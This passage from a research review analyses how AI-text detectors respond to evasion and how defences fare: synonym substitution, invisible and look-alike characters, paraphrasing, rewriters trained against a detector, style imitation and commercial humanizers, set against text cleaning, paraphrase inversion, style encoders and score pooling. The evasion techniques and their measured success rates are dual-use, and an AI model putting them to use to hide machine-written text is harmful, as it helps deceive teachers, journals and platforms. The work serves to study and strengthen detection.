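| Binoculars | 74% | 30% | 80% | 62% | 16% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 22% | 6% | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 58% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 23% | 13% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with the smallest GPT-2 | 38% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 70% |
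| Lastde | 41% | 9% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 71% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 9% | 95% | 98% | 11% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 23% | 9% | 79% | 81% | 10% | 0% |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 | 23% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% and preserved the meaning better than DIPPER did. Most synonyms are less predictable than the model's own words, as in the earlier example of "needed" and "necessitated". People's words are less predictable to begin with, so replacing them made less difference. On average, AI texts' Binoculars scores moved towards the human side about two and a half times as far as human texts' scores did. The synonyms caused almost no human texts to be mistaken for AI text.

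The trained classifiers lost little AUROC (0.01 for RADAR and 0.03 for RoBERTa) because they don't score each word by its probability. But RADAR's detection rate fell from 24% to 16%, and Binoculars caught more of the altered texts than either classifier. DetectRL's word-level changes affected RoBERTa more, lowering its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.69 and its detection rate from 17% to 2%.

Misspelling about 1% of the words mattered much less, lowering Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 72%. Formatting had a larger effect on some detectors. Adding paragraph breaks without changing the wording cut RoBERTa's detection rate from 23% to 1%. RoBERTa may have learned the layout of the HC3 answers along with their style.

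### Characters a reader can't see

Invisible characters had the most extreme effect. With them, log-likelihood flagged 98% of the human texts on RAID and all 1,440 on DetectRL.

An invisible character is one more token for a detector to predict. The word "house" in the earlier example had a log probability of −2.3. If an invisible character follows each letter, the software may split the word into ten tokens, five for the letters and five for the invisible characters. The letters might have an average log probability of −2. The invisible characters come at regular intervals, so the model soon predicts them almost perfectly, and their log probability is close to 0. The total falls from −2.3 to about −10, but the average per token rises to about −1. By this measure, the word has become more predictable, and so more machine-like, regardless of who wrote it.

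*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) explains that look-alike letters also make the software break words into smaller tokens. Whether these fragments look predictable depends on the scoring model. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 70% of human texts containing look-alikes when it used the smallest GPT-2 as its scoring model, but only 1% when it used GPT-Neo. Shill and Nandi also ran Fast-DetectGPT with two Falcon models, which raised its AUROC on unaltered text, but it then flagged 99.9% of human texts with invisible characters, compared with 2% when it used GPT-Neo.

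The two trained classifiers flagged no texts containing either kind of character, probably because the fragments resembled neither the human nor the AI texts in their training data. AUROC can be misleading here. When invisible characters were added to the AI texts, RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 while its detection rate fell from 24% to zero, because the altered texts scored higher than most human texts but stayed below the threshold.

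The 98% and 100% figures come from inserting so many invisible characters that hardly any three neighbouring characters of the original text were still next to each other. A student who copies a passage from a web page may pick up a few invisible characters, but the study doesn't show that so few would cause a false flag.

### Cleaning the text first

Software can reverse these changes before the detector scores the text. Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC, a standard procedure that converts variant forms of a character to a plain one. For invisible characters, this restored every detector's original detection rate and cut the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate from 98.5% to 1.0%. For look-alikes on RAID, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Collapsing repeated spaces into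 a single space also reversed the effect of extra spaces.

The table of look-alikes is necessary because NFKC treats a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" as different letters. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), swapping in look-alikes got 41% of AI texts past a RoBERTa detector. NFKC alone left that figure unchanged, but a table of look-alikes cut it to 2%. The same detector also wrongly flagged 76% of human-written scientific abstracts at its default threshold, a fault that cleaning the text can't fix.

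A larger table of replacements can be worse. When Shill and Nandi used the 1,861 replacements in Unicode's official list, they changed 15% of the unaltered documents in RAID, compared with 3% for the short table. The larger table also made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human texts.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) also recommends cleaning text before a detector scores it, but not cleaning the training data. Its training data included altered examples, and cleaning them removed the alterations the detector could have learned from.

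Cleaning the text doesn't help with synonyms. Software can detect a Cyrillic letter in an English word, but if someone replaces "needed" with "necessitated", the new word is also ordinary English and nothing in the text shows the change.

### Combining several detectors

Different changes affect different detectors, so combining detectors might protect against more kinds of change. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various Machine-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) tested this by training a tree ensemble to combine the outputs of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, Binoculars and five style features, such as word length and lexical diversity. They then ran 201 AI texts through a commercial paraphraser and mixed them with 201 human texts.

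| Method | F1 before | F1 after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Style features | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| Style features and RoBERTa | 0.764 | 0.651 |
| Style features and Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 |

Before paraphrasing, the full combination beat the style features by 0.085. Afterwards, the difference was 0.004, which is far too small to be meaningful with 402 texts. Shportko and Verbitsky conclude that paraphrasing weakens the best-performing methods the most, and Binoculars did have the largest drop.

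After paraphrasing, only the style features and the full combination scored higher than a program that flagged every text as AI-written would, and only slightly. Such a program would have an F1 of 0.667, because half of the 402 texts were AI-written. The size of each drop is less certain, because the earlier scores come from a much larger test set and F1 depends on the share of AI texts. The experiment shows that these three methods did poorly together on this paraphraser's output, but not that combining detectors is useless in general.

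### Undoing a paraphrase or adding another

A combination of detectors still has to score the reworded text. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, tried to recover the original wording first:

1. A RoBERTa classifier decides whether a model has paraphrased the text. If not, the text goes straight to the detector.
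2. If so, a language model trained on pairs of originals and paraphrases writes 100 guesses at the original.
3. Software picks the guess whose style differs most from the paraphrase.
4. An ordinary detector scores that guess.

Another model can learn to reverse paraphrasing because paraphrasers change text in consistent ways. It recovers the original wording better for AI text than for human text, because AI wording is more predictable. On Reddit comments, the best of the model's 100 guesses overlapped with the original wording about twice as much for AI texts as for human ones.

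The test set had equal numbers of human texts, paraphrased human texts and paraphrased AI texts. Paraphrased human texts counted as human, unlike in most studies. The table gives the AUROC without and with the inversion step.

| Detector | Reddit comments | Scientific abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.89 |
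| RADAR | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.56 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.83 |

Rivera Soto and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 22% across seven detectors, with average AUROC rising by about 0.12. The inversion step also helped when they trained it on abstracts and tested it on reviews, or the other way round.

The method depends on recognizing paraphrases correctly. A simpler version, which identified paraphrases by how much the inversion model changed a text, made many mistakes on scientific abstracts and lowered Binoculars' AUROC on them from 0.92 to 0.86. The study doesn't report detection rates at a 1% FPR, so the number of false accusations a school would face is unknown.

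Shill and Nandi paraphrased every suspect text before scoring it, reasoning that a person trying to evade detection can't control what the checker's paraphraser will write. With five paraphrases of each text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered AI text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on AI text that DIPPER had already reworded. The gap between the average human and AI scores shrank from 4.80 to 1.18 because the new paraphrase replaced much of the wording that had distinguished the two kinds of text.

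This finding is compatible with the inversion result, although the paper presents the two as opposites. Inversion tries to restore the original wording, while paraphrasing the text again removes more of it. The evidence for inversion is stronger so far, but nobody has shown that it works at a strict threshold or against a paraphraser that rewrites text very differently.

The examples that a detector compares a suspect text with can also be paraphrased, instead of the text itself. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) describes a detector that measures how similar a suspect text's style is to that of a few samples of a model's writing. It repeats the comparison with paraphrases of those samples to help it recognize text that has been paraphrased.

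*IdeaLens* (2026) makes almost no use of a document's wording. It reduces the document to an outline of its ideas, has a model paraphrase the outline, and classifies only the paraphrased outline, which shares under 1% of its five-word sequences with the document. When the commercial detector Pangram scored these outlines, it labelled almost all of them as AI, including those made from human documents, which is reasonable because a model had written the words. IdeaLens could still separate the human documents from the AI ones. Paraphrasing an AI essay should therefore do little to hide it from such a detector, but a student who used a chatbot's outline and wrote the essay themselves might be flagged.

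## Experiments on rewriting guided by a detector's own score

DIPPER rewords a text without using a detector's score. Someone with access to a detector can select or train a rewriter to lower that detector's score, and this can also lower the scores from detectors not used in the selection or training. In *StealthRL* (2026), detectors set to a 1% false positive rate caught, on average, about 2% of the texts rewritten this way.

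Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) found in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that most rewriting guided by a detector's score still leaves a model's writing style recognizable.

### Representing style as a vector

A style representation is a vector that an encoder computes from a text. Texts by the same author should get similar vectors, whatever their topic. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* describes such an encoder, trained on Reddit comments by five million people. Training moved the vectors of one person's comments from different times closer together and those of different people's comments further apart. People change topics over months and years, so the encoder had to learn more lasting habits, such as the repeated use of a rare word.

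This training used no AI text. The writing habits that distinguish people from each other also distinguished people from models, as if each model were another author.

The style detector works as follows:

1. The checker collects 100 texts by a model.
2. The encoder turns them into a single vector, c, which represents the model's usual style.
3. The encoder turns the suspect text x into a vector f(x), and the detector computes the cosine similarity of the two:

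score = cos(f(x), c)

Rivera Soto and colleagues took the 100 examples from the model before anyone had trained it to evade detection or reworded its output. A high score for text produced after either change therefore means that the text keeps much of the model's original style.

### Results on altered text

The test used short Reddit comments. The table gives AUROCs for some of the seven alterations the team tried, and the last row averages all seven. The "meaning detector" is a control that compares texts by content instead of style.

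| Alteration | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Meaning detector | Style detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first set of models) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Model trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Model trained against the style detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| None (second set of models) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
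| Paraphrasing by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Average of all seven alterations | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Training a model against Fast-DetectGPT pushed that detector's AUROC well below 0.5, so it usually scored the AI texts as more human than the human ones. The AUROC of Binoculars fell just as far, although nobody had trained the model against it. The style detector's AUROC fell by only 0.01, even when it was the target.

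The alterations hurt the zero-shot detectors less than the averages suggest. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scored only 0.65–0.79 on unaltered text, probably because the comments were so short. DIPPER raised their scores, as it did for several detectors in Shill and Nandi's tests. The style detector already had most of its lead on unaltered text.

### How much the examples help

The style detector also had 100 texts from the model it was meant to detect, an advantage the zero-shot detectors lacked. The meaning detector had the same 100 texts and also used cosine similarity, but its encoder represented what a text was about. Its average of 0.73 shows that having examples doesn't by itself explain the style detector's result, because a detector also needs a suitable way to compare them. This doesn't show how well Binoculars would do if it could use examples too.

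A checker seldom knows which model wrote a text, and so which model to collect examples from. Rivera Soto and colleagues therefore tested the detector with examples from a different model than the one that wrote the text, using two sizes of Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo. They measured AUROC only over FPRs up to 1%, rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5. A score of 0.75 means that the detector catches about half the AI texts on average over that range. On Mistral-Nemo's texts, the detector scored 0.81 with examples from Mistral-Nemo and 0.75–0.76 with examples from Qwen3. These results suggest that chatbots share much of their style, but the test covered only three open models.

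A privately fine-tuned model could be harder to match, because the checker would have no examples of its output. *When Detection Fails* found a sharp fall in detection in that situation, though the study didn't use this style detector.

*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026), by the same three researchers, reduces the need for examples. It defines style as whatever a paraphrase changes. During training, a language model tries to recover a human text from its paraphrase using two vectors, one for meaning and one for style. The encoder that produces the meaning vector stays fixed, so the style encoder can help only by supplying what the meaning vector leaves out.

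With one example, the resulting detector scored 0.69 on the strict measure, the same as Binoculars, and with five it scored 0.96. Its score stayed above 0.90 when DIPPER had reworded most of the suspect texts, if the examples included some of DIPPER's paraphrases. Another version needs no examples from the suspect model but must be trained on labelled texts. It scored 0.78 on the MAGE benchmark, compared with 0.54 for Binoculars and 0.81 for an ordinary trained classifier.

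### Imitating one person

Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that the style detector held up because training a model to seem less like a machine gives it no particular human style to adopt. To test this, they built a rewriter that imitates a chosen person's writing while also avoiding detection. When only one text was available, the rewriter defeated all nine detectors they tried, including three that use style.

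Imitating a writer's style without training against detectors is much less effective at evading them. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote comments in the style of a particular person, the style detector's AUROC was still 0.98. The research organization Epoch AI had three 2026 models write passages of about 500 words in the styles of 99 published authors. Pangram missed 10% of them, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. On scientific writing, the detectors missed 24–29%. With ordinary prompts on the same topics, no detector missed more than 1%.

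Zero-shot detectors can do far worse on imitations. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025), five detectors had AUROCs below 0.5 on literary imitations, so they tended to rate an imitation as more human than the real author's text.

Rewriting text to evade a detector can change its meaning, and the style it copies may not suit the occasion. One rewritten product review praised a blender for its "perfect consistancy" and called it "soo much quieter". Such misspellings look natural on a shopping site but could lower a student's mark in an essay.

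### Pooling documents

The imitations became detectable again when Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged a detector's scores over several texts. The table gives the strict AUROC of the best detector on blog posts by the three newer open models.

| Texts averaged | Unaltered AI text | AI text rewritten to imitate a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

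The rewriter was trained on Reddit comments, which may explain why it did worse on blogs. With ten texts, the best detector scored only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. These figures are also biased in the checker's favour, because the team picked the best of the nine detectors at each step after seeing the results.

Averaging scores across texts helps because random variation between texts partly cancels, while a consistent difference remains. Suppose human texts have an average score of 0 and rewritten AI texts 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a 1% FPR, the detector catches about 3% of single AI texts. The average score of 25 independent texts has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the detection rate rises to 57%. With 100 texts, it exceeds 99%. This is the same effect as in the theorem on sample size.

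The example assumes that everyone's writing has the same long-run average score. If people's averages instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one honest person in six has a higher average than the rewritten AI texts, however many documents the checker collects. Flagging only 1% of honest people then requires a threshold of about 1.16, which is far too high to catch AI texts that average 0.5.

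The experiment did not test this problem. Its Reddit, Amazon and blog collections contained only one text per person, so an average over 50 human texts combined the writing of 50 different people. The results show that the rewriter's output as a whole differs from human writing as a whole, but not how often a set of 50 posts by one honest person would be wrongly flagged.

Consistent errors of this kind are plausible. *Style as a Confound* found that professional editing of human academic writing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and that heavier editing was associated with larger changes. If a researcher always uses the same editor, a detector's scores for all of their papers could shift in the same direction.

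### Rules for combining verdicts

Flagging a source when any one of its texts is flagged makes false positives more common, as it does with the segments of a long document. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on applications to an American master's program that required five essays. At its loosest setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020, but 6.4% of that year's applicants had at least one flagged essay. Independent errors would have produced a rate of 1 − 0.986⁵, or 6.8%, so the errors hardly clustered by applicant.

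This is encouraging for GPTZero, because requiring two flagged essays would cut the false positive rate for applicants to about 0.2% if errors are independent. A style detector's errors might cluster more, since its encoder is trained to give one person's texts similar vectors. A two-essay rule would also miss people who used AI for only one essay. Applicants with any flagged essays in 2023 and 2024 averaged 2.32 flagged essays each.

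Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, offer a rule for sources that keep publishing. The detector starts with an imaginary stake, W, of 1. For each new text y from the source, it picks a human text x for comparison and updates the stake:

new W = W × [1 − θ(φ(x) − φ(y))]

Here φ is any detector's score, and θ is the size and direction of the bet, which the detector sets using the results of earlier rounds. If the source's texts have the same average score as the human texts, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the test runs. If the averages differ, the stake tends to grow, and the detector flags the source when the stake reaches 100.

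On news written by three Google models, the best scores led to a flag after about 100 articles on average. This result required knowing in advance how much the scores varied and how much the two human news collections in the test differed. When Chen and Wang estimated these quantities from small samples, most detectors needed about 300 articles, and some exceeded their intended false positive rate.

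The method allows for a margin, ε, between human writers, so differences between human collections matter. If ε is too small, the detector will eventually flag any person whose average differs from that of the comparison texts by more than ε, but if it is too large, the detector will miss models. With Fast-DetectGPT, human news and human biomedical abstracts differed by 0.36 on average, while human news and AI-written abstracts differed by 0.73. This leaves little room for a safe margin unless the comparison texts are of the same kind as the texts being tested.

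### Who has enough documents

Social media platforms are in the best position to combine detector scores across many texts, because they keep each user's posts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR on all of an account's posts, then uses the average score, the spread and the share of high scores as evidence. Search engines could do something similar for websites. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) combines Binoculars scores from at least 15 pages per site.

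A platform may also have posts that a user wrote before ChatGPT existed. Comparing the user's new posts with these would remove most of the bias specific to that user, unless their writing had changed for other reasons. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applies this idea to whole communities. If AI posts score S units above human ones and a community's average rises by δ more than that of comparison communities, the share of AI posts has risen by about δ/S. For example, if S = 3 and δ = 0.3, the share would have risen by about ten percentage points.

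Platforms also have evidence besides the text. In a test on 2,432 Twitter accounts, *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found that account history alone identified bots about as well as history and text together. Rewriting the bots' posts didn't change this result. But such a detector identifies automated accounts, so it wouldn't catch a real person who posts AI text.

A journal may receive thousands of submissions but only one or two from most authors. It can therefore estimate how much AI text it receives more reliably than it can judge an author. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) does this by treating a collection of papers or reviews as a mixture:

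(1 − α)P + αQ

P and Q are the word frequencies of human and AI text, and software finds the share α of AI text that best fits the collection. The estimate doesn't identify who used AI, and rewriting that imitates human word choices would probably make it too low. Conference organizers can sometimes examine individual reviewers, because one person may write several reviews for the same conference, but this is far fewer than the 100 or more texts Chen and Wang's method needed.

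Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that universities keep students' earlier essays and discussion posts. These are useful only if the university knows how the student wrote them. A student may use AI for one assignment and not the next, and pooling the assignments would then weaken the evidence.

A teacher with a single essay has little text to pool, but its paragraphs add some evidence because an essay is longer than the Reddit comments. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested 250 essays and found that, with five paragraphs, the best detector's strict AUROC was between 0.74 and 1.00, depending on how the rewriter had processed the essay. At 0.74, the detector misses about half the rewritten essays, and the teacher wouldn't know which figure applied. Records of how the student wrote the essay could provide separate evidence. *Humanly* (2026) describes writing software that logs a document's history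 and signs a certificate, so that a reader can check whether anyone has since altered the signed details.

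## Tests of commercial detectors against humanizer software

Training a rewriter against a detector takes skill, but anyone can pay for a humanizer. *DAMAGE*, a 2025 paper by Pangram staff, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers. It describes students as their main market, along with marketers who may publish hundreds of AI-written blog posts. Humanizer companies seldom explain how their software works, so researchers test it by running AI texts through it and seeing how detectors score the results.

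Three tests produced very different results. Jabarian and Imas found that a humanizer barely affected Pangram. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that a different humanizer got nearly everything past a later version of Pangram. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analyzed public scores for 11 humanizers, which ranged from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

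| | Jabarian and Imas | Karr and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| AI texts | Four models' versions of 1,992 human passages in six genres | One model's three versions of each of 642 abstracts | 33 texts by six models in seven genres |
| Humanizers | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Detectors | Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an old RoBERTa | Pangram and GPTZero | Seven commercial detectors |
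| Threshold | Fitted to each genre | 0.5 | None |
| Result after humanizing | Pangram missed 0–5%, OriginalityAI 2–21%, GPTZero 26–77% | Both missed 96–99% | Average "human" probability of 0.13–0.96, depending on the humanizer |

### One humanizer in 2025

Jabarian and Imas used human passages from before 2020, so none could contain ChatGPT's writing. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar content and length to every passage. The researchers then ran all the AI passages through one humanizer at its default setting. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the genres and models.

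| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | Humanized AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2% | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| OpenAI's old RoBERTa | 31–78% | 1–51% | 15–95% |

Pangram detected longer texts somewhat more reliably. It missed none of the nearly 4,800 humanized novel excerpts and résumés, which were typically 700–1,000 words long before humanizing. Its highest miss rate, 5%, was on product reviews of about 80 words.

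Jabarian and Imas chose thresholds in a way that favoured the detectors. For each detector and genre, they used the test texts themselves to find the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. A school would have to pick its thresholds in advance and would probably get worse results. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. But its result for novels can't come from a lenient threshold, because 1.0 is the top of the scale.

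### Caps on false positives

Thresholds fitted this way treat a missed AI text and a false accusation as equally bad. Jabarian and Imas therefore also compared the detectors under several "policy caps", their name for an institution's limit on the FPR. A cap means the same thing for every detector, while a score of 0.7 may mean different things for different detectors. The table gives the share of unhumanized AI texts missed, from the easiest of the four models to the hardest.

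| Cap on the FPR | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1–2% | 7–51% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 1–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–3% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–3% |

GPTZero missed every AI text when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%, but almost none when the cap was 1%, because of about 14 human passages. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages must have scored close to the maximum, like most of the AI texts. A 1% cap allows these false positives, but meeting a 0.5% cap requires a threshold above their scores, where GPTZero flags no AI text either.

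The sample of 1,992 human passages is too small to show whether a detector meets the strictest cap, an FPR of 0.01%. A single wrong flag gives an FPR of 0.05%, so Pangram's one error put it over the cap. Even a detector with no errors on that many passages could have a true FPR of up to about 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas also didn't report how often detectors missed humanized text under the caps, which a school worried about humanizers would want to know.

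Jabarian and Imas expect detectors, models and humanizers to keep changing, so they recommend regular public audits. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* presents these audits as a way for organizations to keep their use of detectors effective and fair. They also suggest that schools set a strict cap, partly because it should spare students who only use a tool like Grammarly, though the next test gives some reason to doubt that it would.

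### Polished and humanized abstracts

Karr and colleagues collected 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025, in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three versions of each: one polished, one polished with the whole article as context, and one newly written from the article alone. The team scored all the texts with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero before and after running them through a humanizer. Where the table gives a range, the two numbers are for the two periods.

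| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Polished from the abstract alone | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| Polished with the article as context | 80–82% | 45–51% |
| New abstract written from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| All three AI versions, humanized | 2–3% | 4% |
| Originals from 2013–2015, humanized | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The detectors also flagged some of the recent originals, but nobody knows which of those authors had used AI.

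Karr and colleagues conclude that "honest" AI editing is more likely to be punished than cheating with a humanizer. The comparison is fair as a warning about policy, but it mixes two ways of labelling the same texts. Pangram flagged 64–80% of polished abstracts as AI, which is an error only if those abstracts count as human. The 96–99% figure for missed texts counts every polished abstract as AI, and by that standard Pangram's flags were correct. Karr and colleagues also caution against treating the two figures as the same kind of error.

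The polishing also went beyond proofreading, since Gemini was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human. In this respect the abstracts resemble the rewritten human texts in ARB, of which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 15–31%. The commercial detectors were more sensitive to this kind of rewriting.

Part of the disagreement is about what a Pangram score means. Since version 3.0, Pangram has sorted text into human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted and fully AI-generated. The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy* quotes the company's admission that the boundaries are "more of an art than a science". In version 3.3, scores from 0.5 to 0.75 mean "moderately AI-assisted", according to *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026). With a cut-off at 0.5, a writer can therefore be accused of using AI to generate text that Pangram rates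 as only moderately assisted. However, few of the polished abstracts scored near the cut-off, so a somewhat stricter threshold would have protected few of their authors. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of recent polished abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%.

Before humanizing, the two detectors tended to give higher scores to the same texts, with a rank correlation of 0.72–0.74. Afterwards the correlation was 0.10–0.19. The humanizer also lengthened the texts from an average of 180 words to 229 and left fewer long and academic words, which had been associated with higher scores in the original texts. This is consistent with the humanizer removing the signs the detectors relied on, but doesn't prove that the software works this way.

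### Eleven humanizers and seven detectors

A public leaderboard tests commercial humanizers every month. In the October 2026 test, 11 products rewrote 33 AI-written texts, including essays, business emails, blog posts and news articles. Seven commercial detectors then gave each of the 363 outputs a probability of being human-written. Wang and colleagues averaged these probabilities for each product. Nine of the averages were between 0.60 and 0.96, and the other two were below 0.2.

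One of those two products was the humanizer that got at least 96% of the AI abstracts past both detectors in Karr and colleagues' test.

The low score is an average over seven detectors, so the humanizer could still have fooled one of them. If one detector gave every text a 91% chance of being human and the other six gave 0%, the average would be 0.13, the lowest on the leaderboard. But if Pangram and GPTZero were both among the seven and each still rated the texts about 96% human on average, they alone would bring the average to 2 × 0.96 / 7, or about 0.27. Averaging can therefore explain the conflict only if at least one of those two was not among the seven, which Wang and colleagues don't name, or had become much better at catching this humanizer.

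A detector update could have done that. Karr and colleagues used Pangram 3.2. In May 2026, Pangram (2026) announced version 3.3 and said that it caught twice as many commercially humanized texts. Version 4 followed, and The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that version 3 would remain available only until 30 September. If the leaderboard includes Pangram, its October scores probably come from version 4. Detector companies also have a reason to train on the output of well-known humanizers, so a humanizer's success may lead them to release an update that detects its output.

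The humanizer may have changed too. Karr and colleagues tested one version at one setting, and the leaderboard may have used others. Genre is another possible reason, since formal abstracts give a humanizer different material from emails and blog posts. The human origin of the polished abstracts is a less likely reason, because the detectors flagged 3–4% of the humanized abstracts that had been polished from the abstract alone, about the same as for all the humanized AI versions together.

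Three further tests would separate most of these explanations:

- Scoring Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts again with the current detectors would show the effect of detector updates, because the texts would be the same.
- Running the unhumanized abstracts through the current humanizer at several settings would show whether the product or the setting matters.
- The leaderboard publishes every detector's score for every text, so anyone can check whether the low average hides one detector that failed.

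Scoring new texts with the old detectors, the reverse of the first test, may no longer be possible. Companies can update detectors without notice, so in June 2026 Epoch AI fixed the versions for its own study, which didn't test humanizers.

### What the companies report

The companies' own figures conflict too, and each company's product wins its own test by a wide margin. Thomas's *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, an undated post on GPTZero's website, reports a test on 1,000 texts from more than a dozen paraphrasing tools. GPTZero caught 93.5% of them, OriginalityAI caught 57.3% and Pangram 3 caught 50.2%. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* reproduces a table of results from Pangram's side, in which GPTZero scores 35% on humanized text and a version of Pangram designed for such text scores 94%.

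Both sets of numbers could be accurate. A company can train its detector on the tools it later tests with, while its competitors' detectors may not have been trained on them. The version of a competitor's product also matters. Thomas ran a "lite" version of OriginalityAI, whereas Jabarian and Imas used its "Turbo" version. Neither comparison reports how many human texts each detector flagged, so a detector could have done well partly by flagging more texts of both kinds.

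Pangram says that version 4 finds the AI content in texts from 13 common humanizers 98.83% of the time and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human writing. The company had earlier said that version 3.2 caught humanized text at four times the rate of version 3.1, and that version 3.3 doubled the rate again. That is an eightfold increase, so if the company used similar test texts each time, version 3.1 caught at most 12.5% of them. Jabarian and Imas found almost no misses with a 2025 version, but they tried only one humanizer, and the company's tests probably contain much harder examples.

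Pangram says several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing. This trade-off supports the case for reporting false positive rates and miss rates together. Masrour and colleagues list false positive rates for 12 kinds of human text, from speeches to poetry, but no miss rate for humanized text.

Turnitin made a similar claim in August 2025 but gave fewer numbers. It said it had trained its model to recognize the patterns left by leading humanizers. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) pointed out that outsiders would have to test this. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Karr and colleagues included Turnitin in their tests.

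Humanizer makers advertise just as confidently. Karr and colleagues note that one company offers a refund if a detector flags its humanizer's output and also promotes its own AI detector as more than 99% accurate. Thomas shows two products that promised to get a text past GPTZero, but GPTZero flagged the text.

### Changed numbers, names and quotations

A humanized text may pass a detector and no longer say what the draft said. The leaderboard checks meaning with a similarity score between the two texts' vectors, but such a score hardly moves when one date or name changes. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that looks for three kinds of detail in the original and checks whether each one is still in the rewrite:

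- numbers and dates, which it compares by value, so that "$1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million";
- names of people and organizations, for which a surname or a standard acronym is enough;
- passages of at least three words in quotation marks, which must reappear word for word.

Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one detail such as a number, name or quotation. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35–65% of those 20 texts. Each lost between 2 and 13 of the 56 numbers and up to 8 of the 23 names. None kept more than 4 of the 15 quotations intact.

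Including the quotations overstates the damage, because only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The rest included sample phrases and a technical term, which a writer could reword without making anything false. Without the quotations, the share of texts with a change still ranged from 11% to 58% across products, and was above 20% for all but one. Each percentage is based on about 20 texts, so small differences between products mean little.

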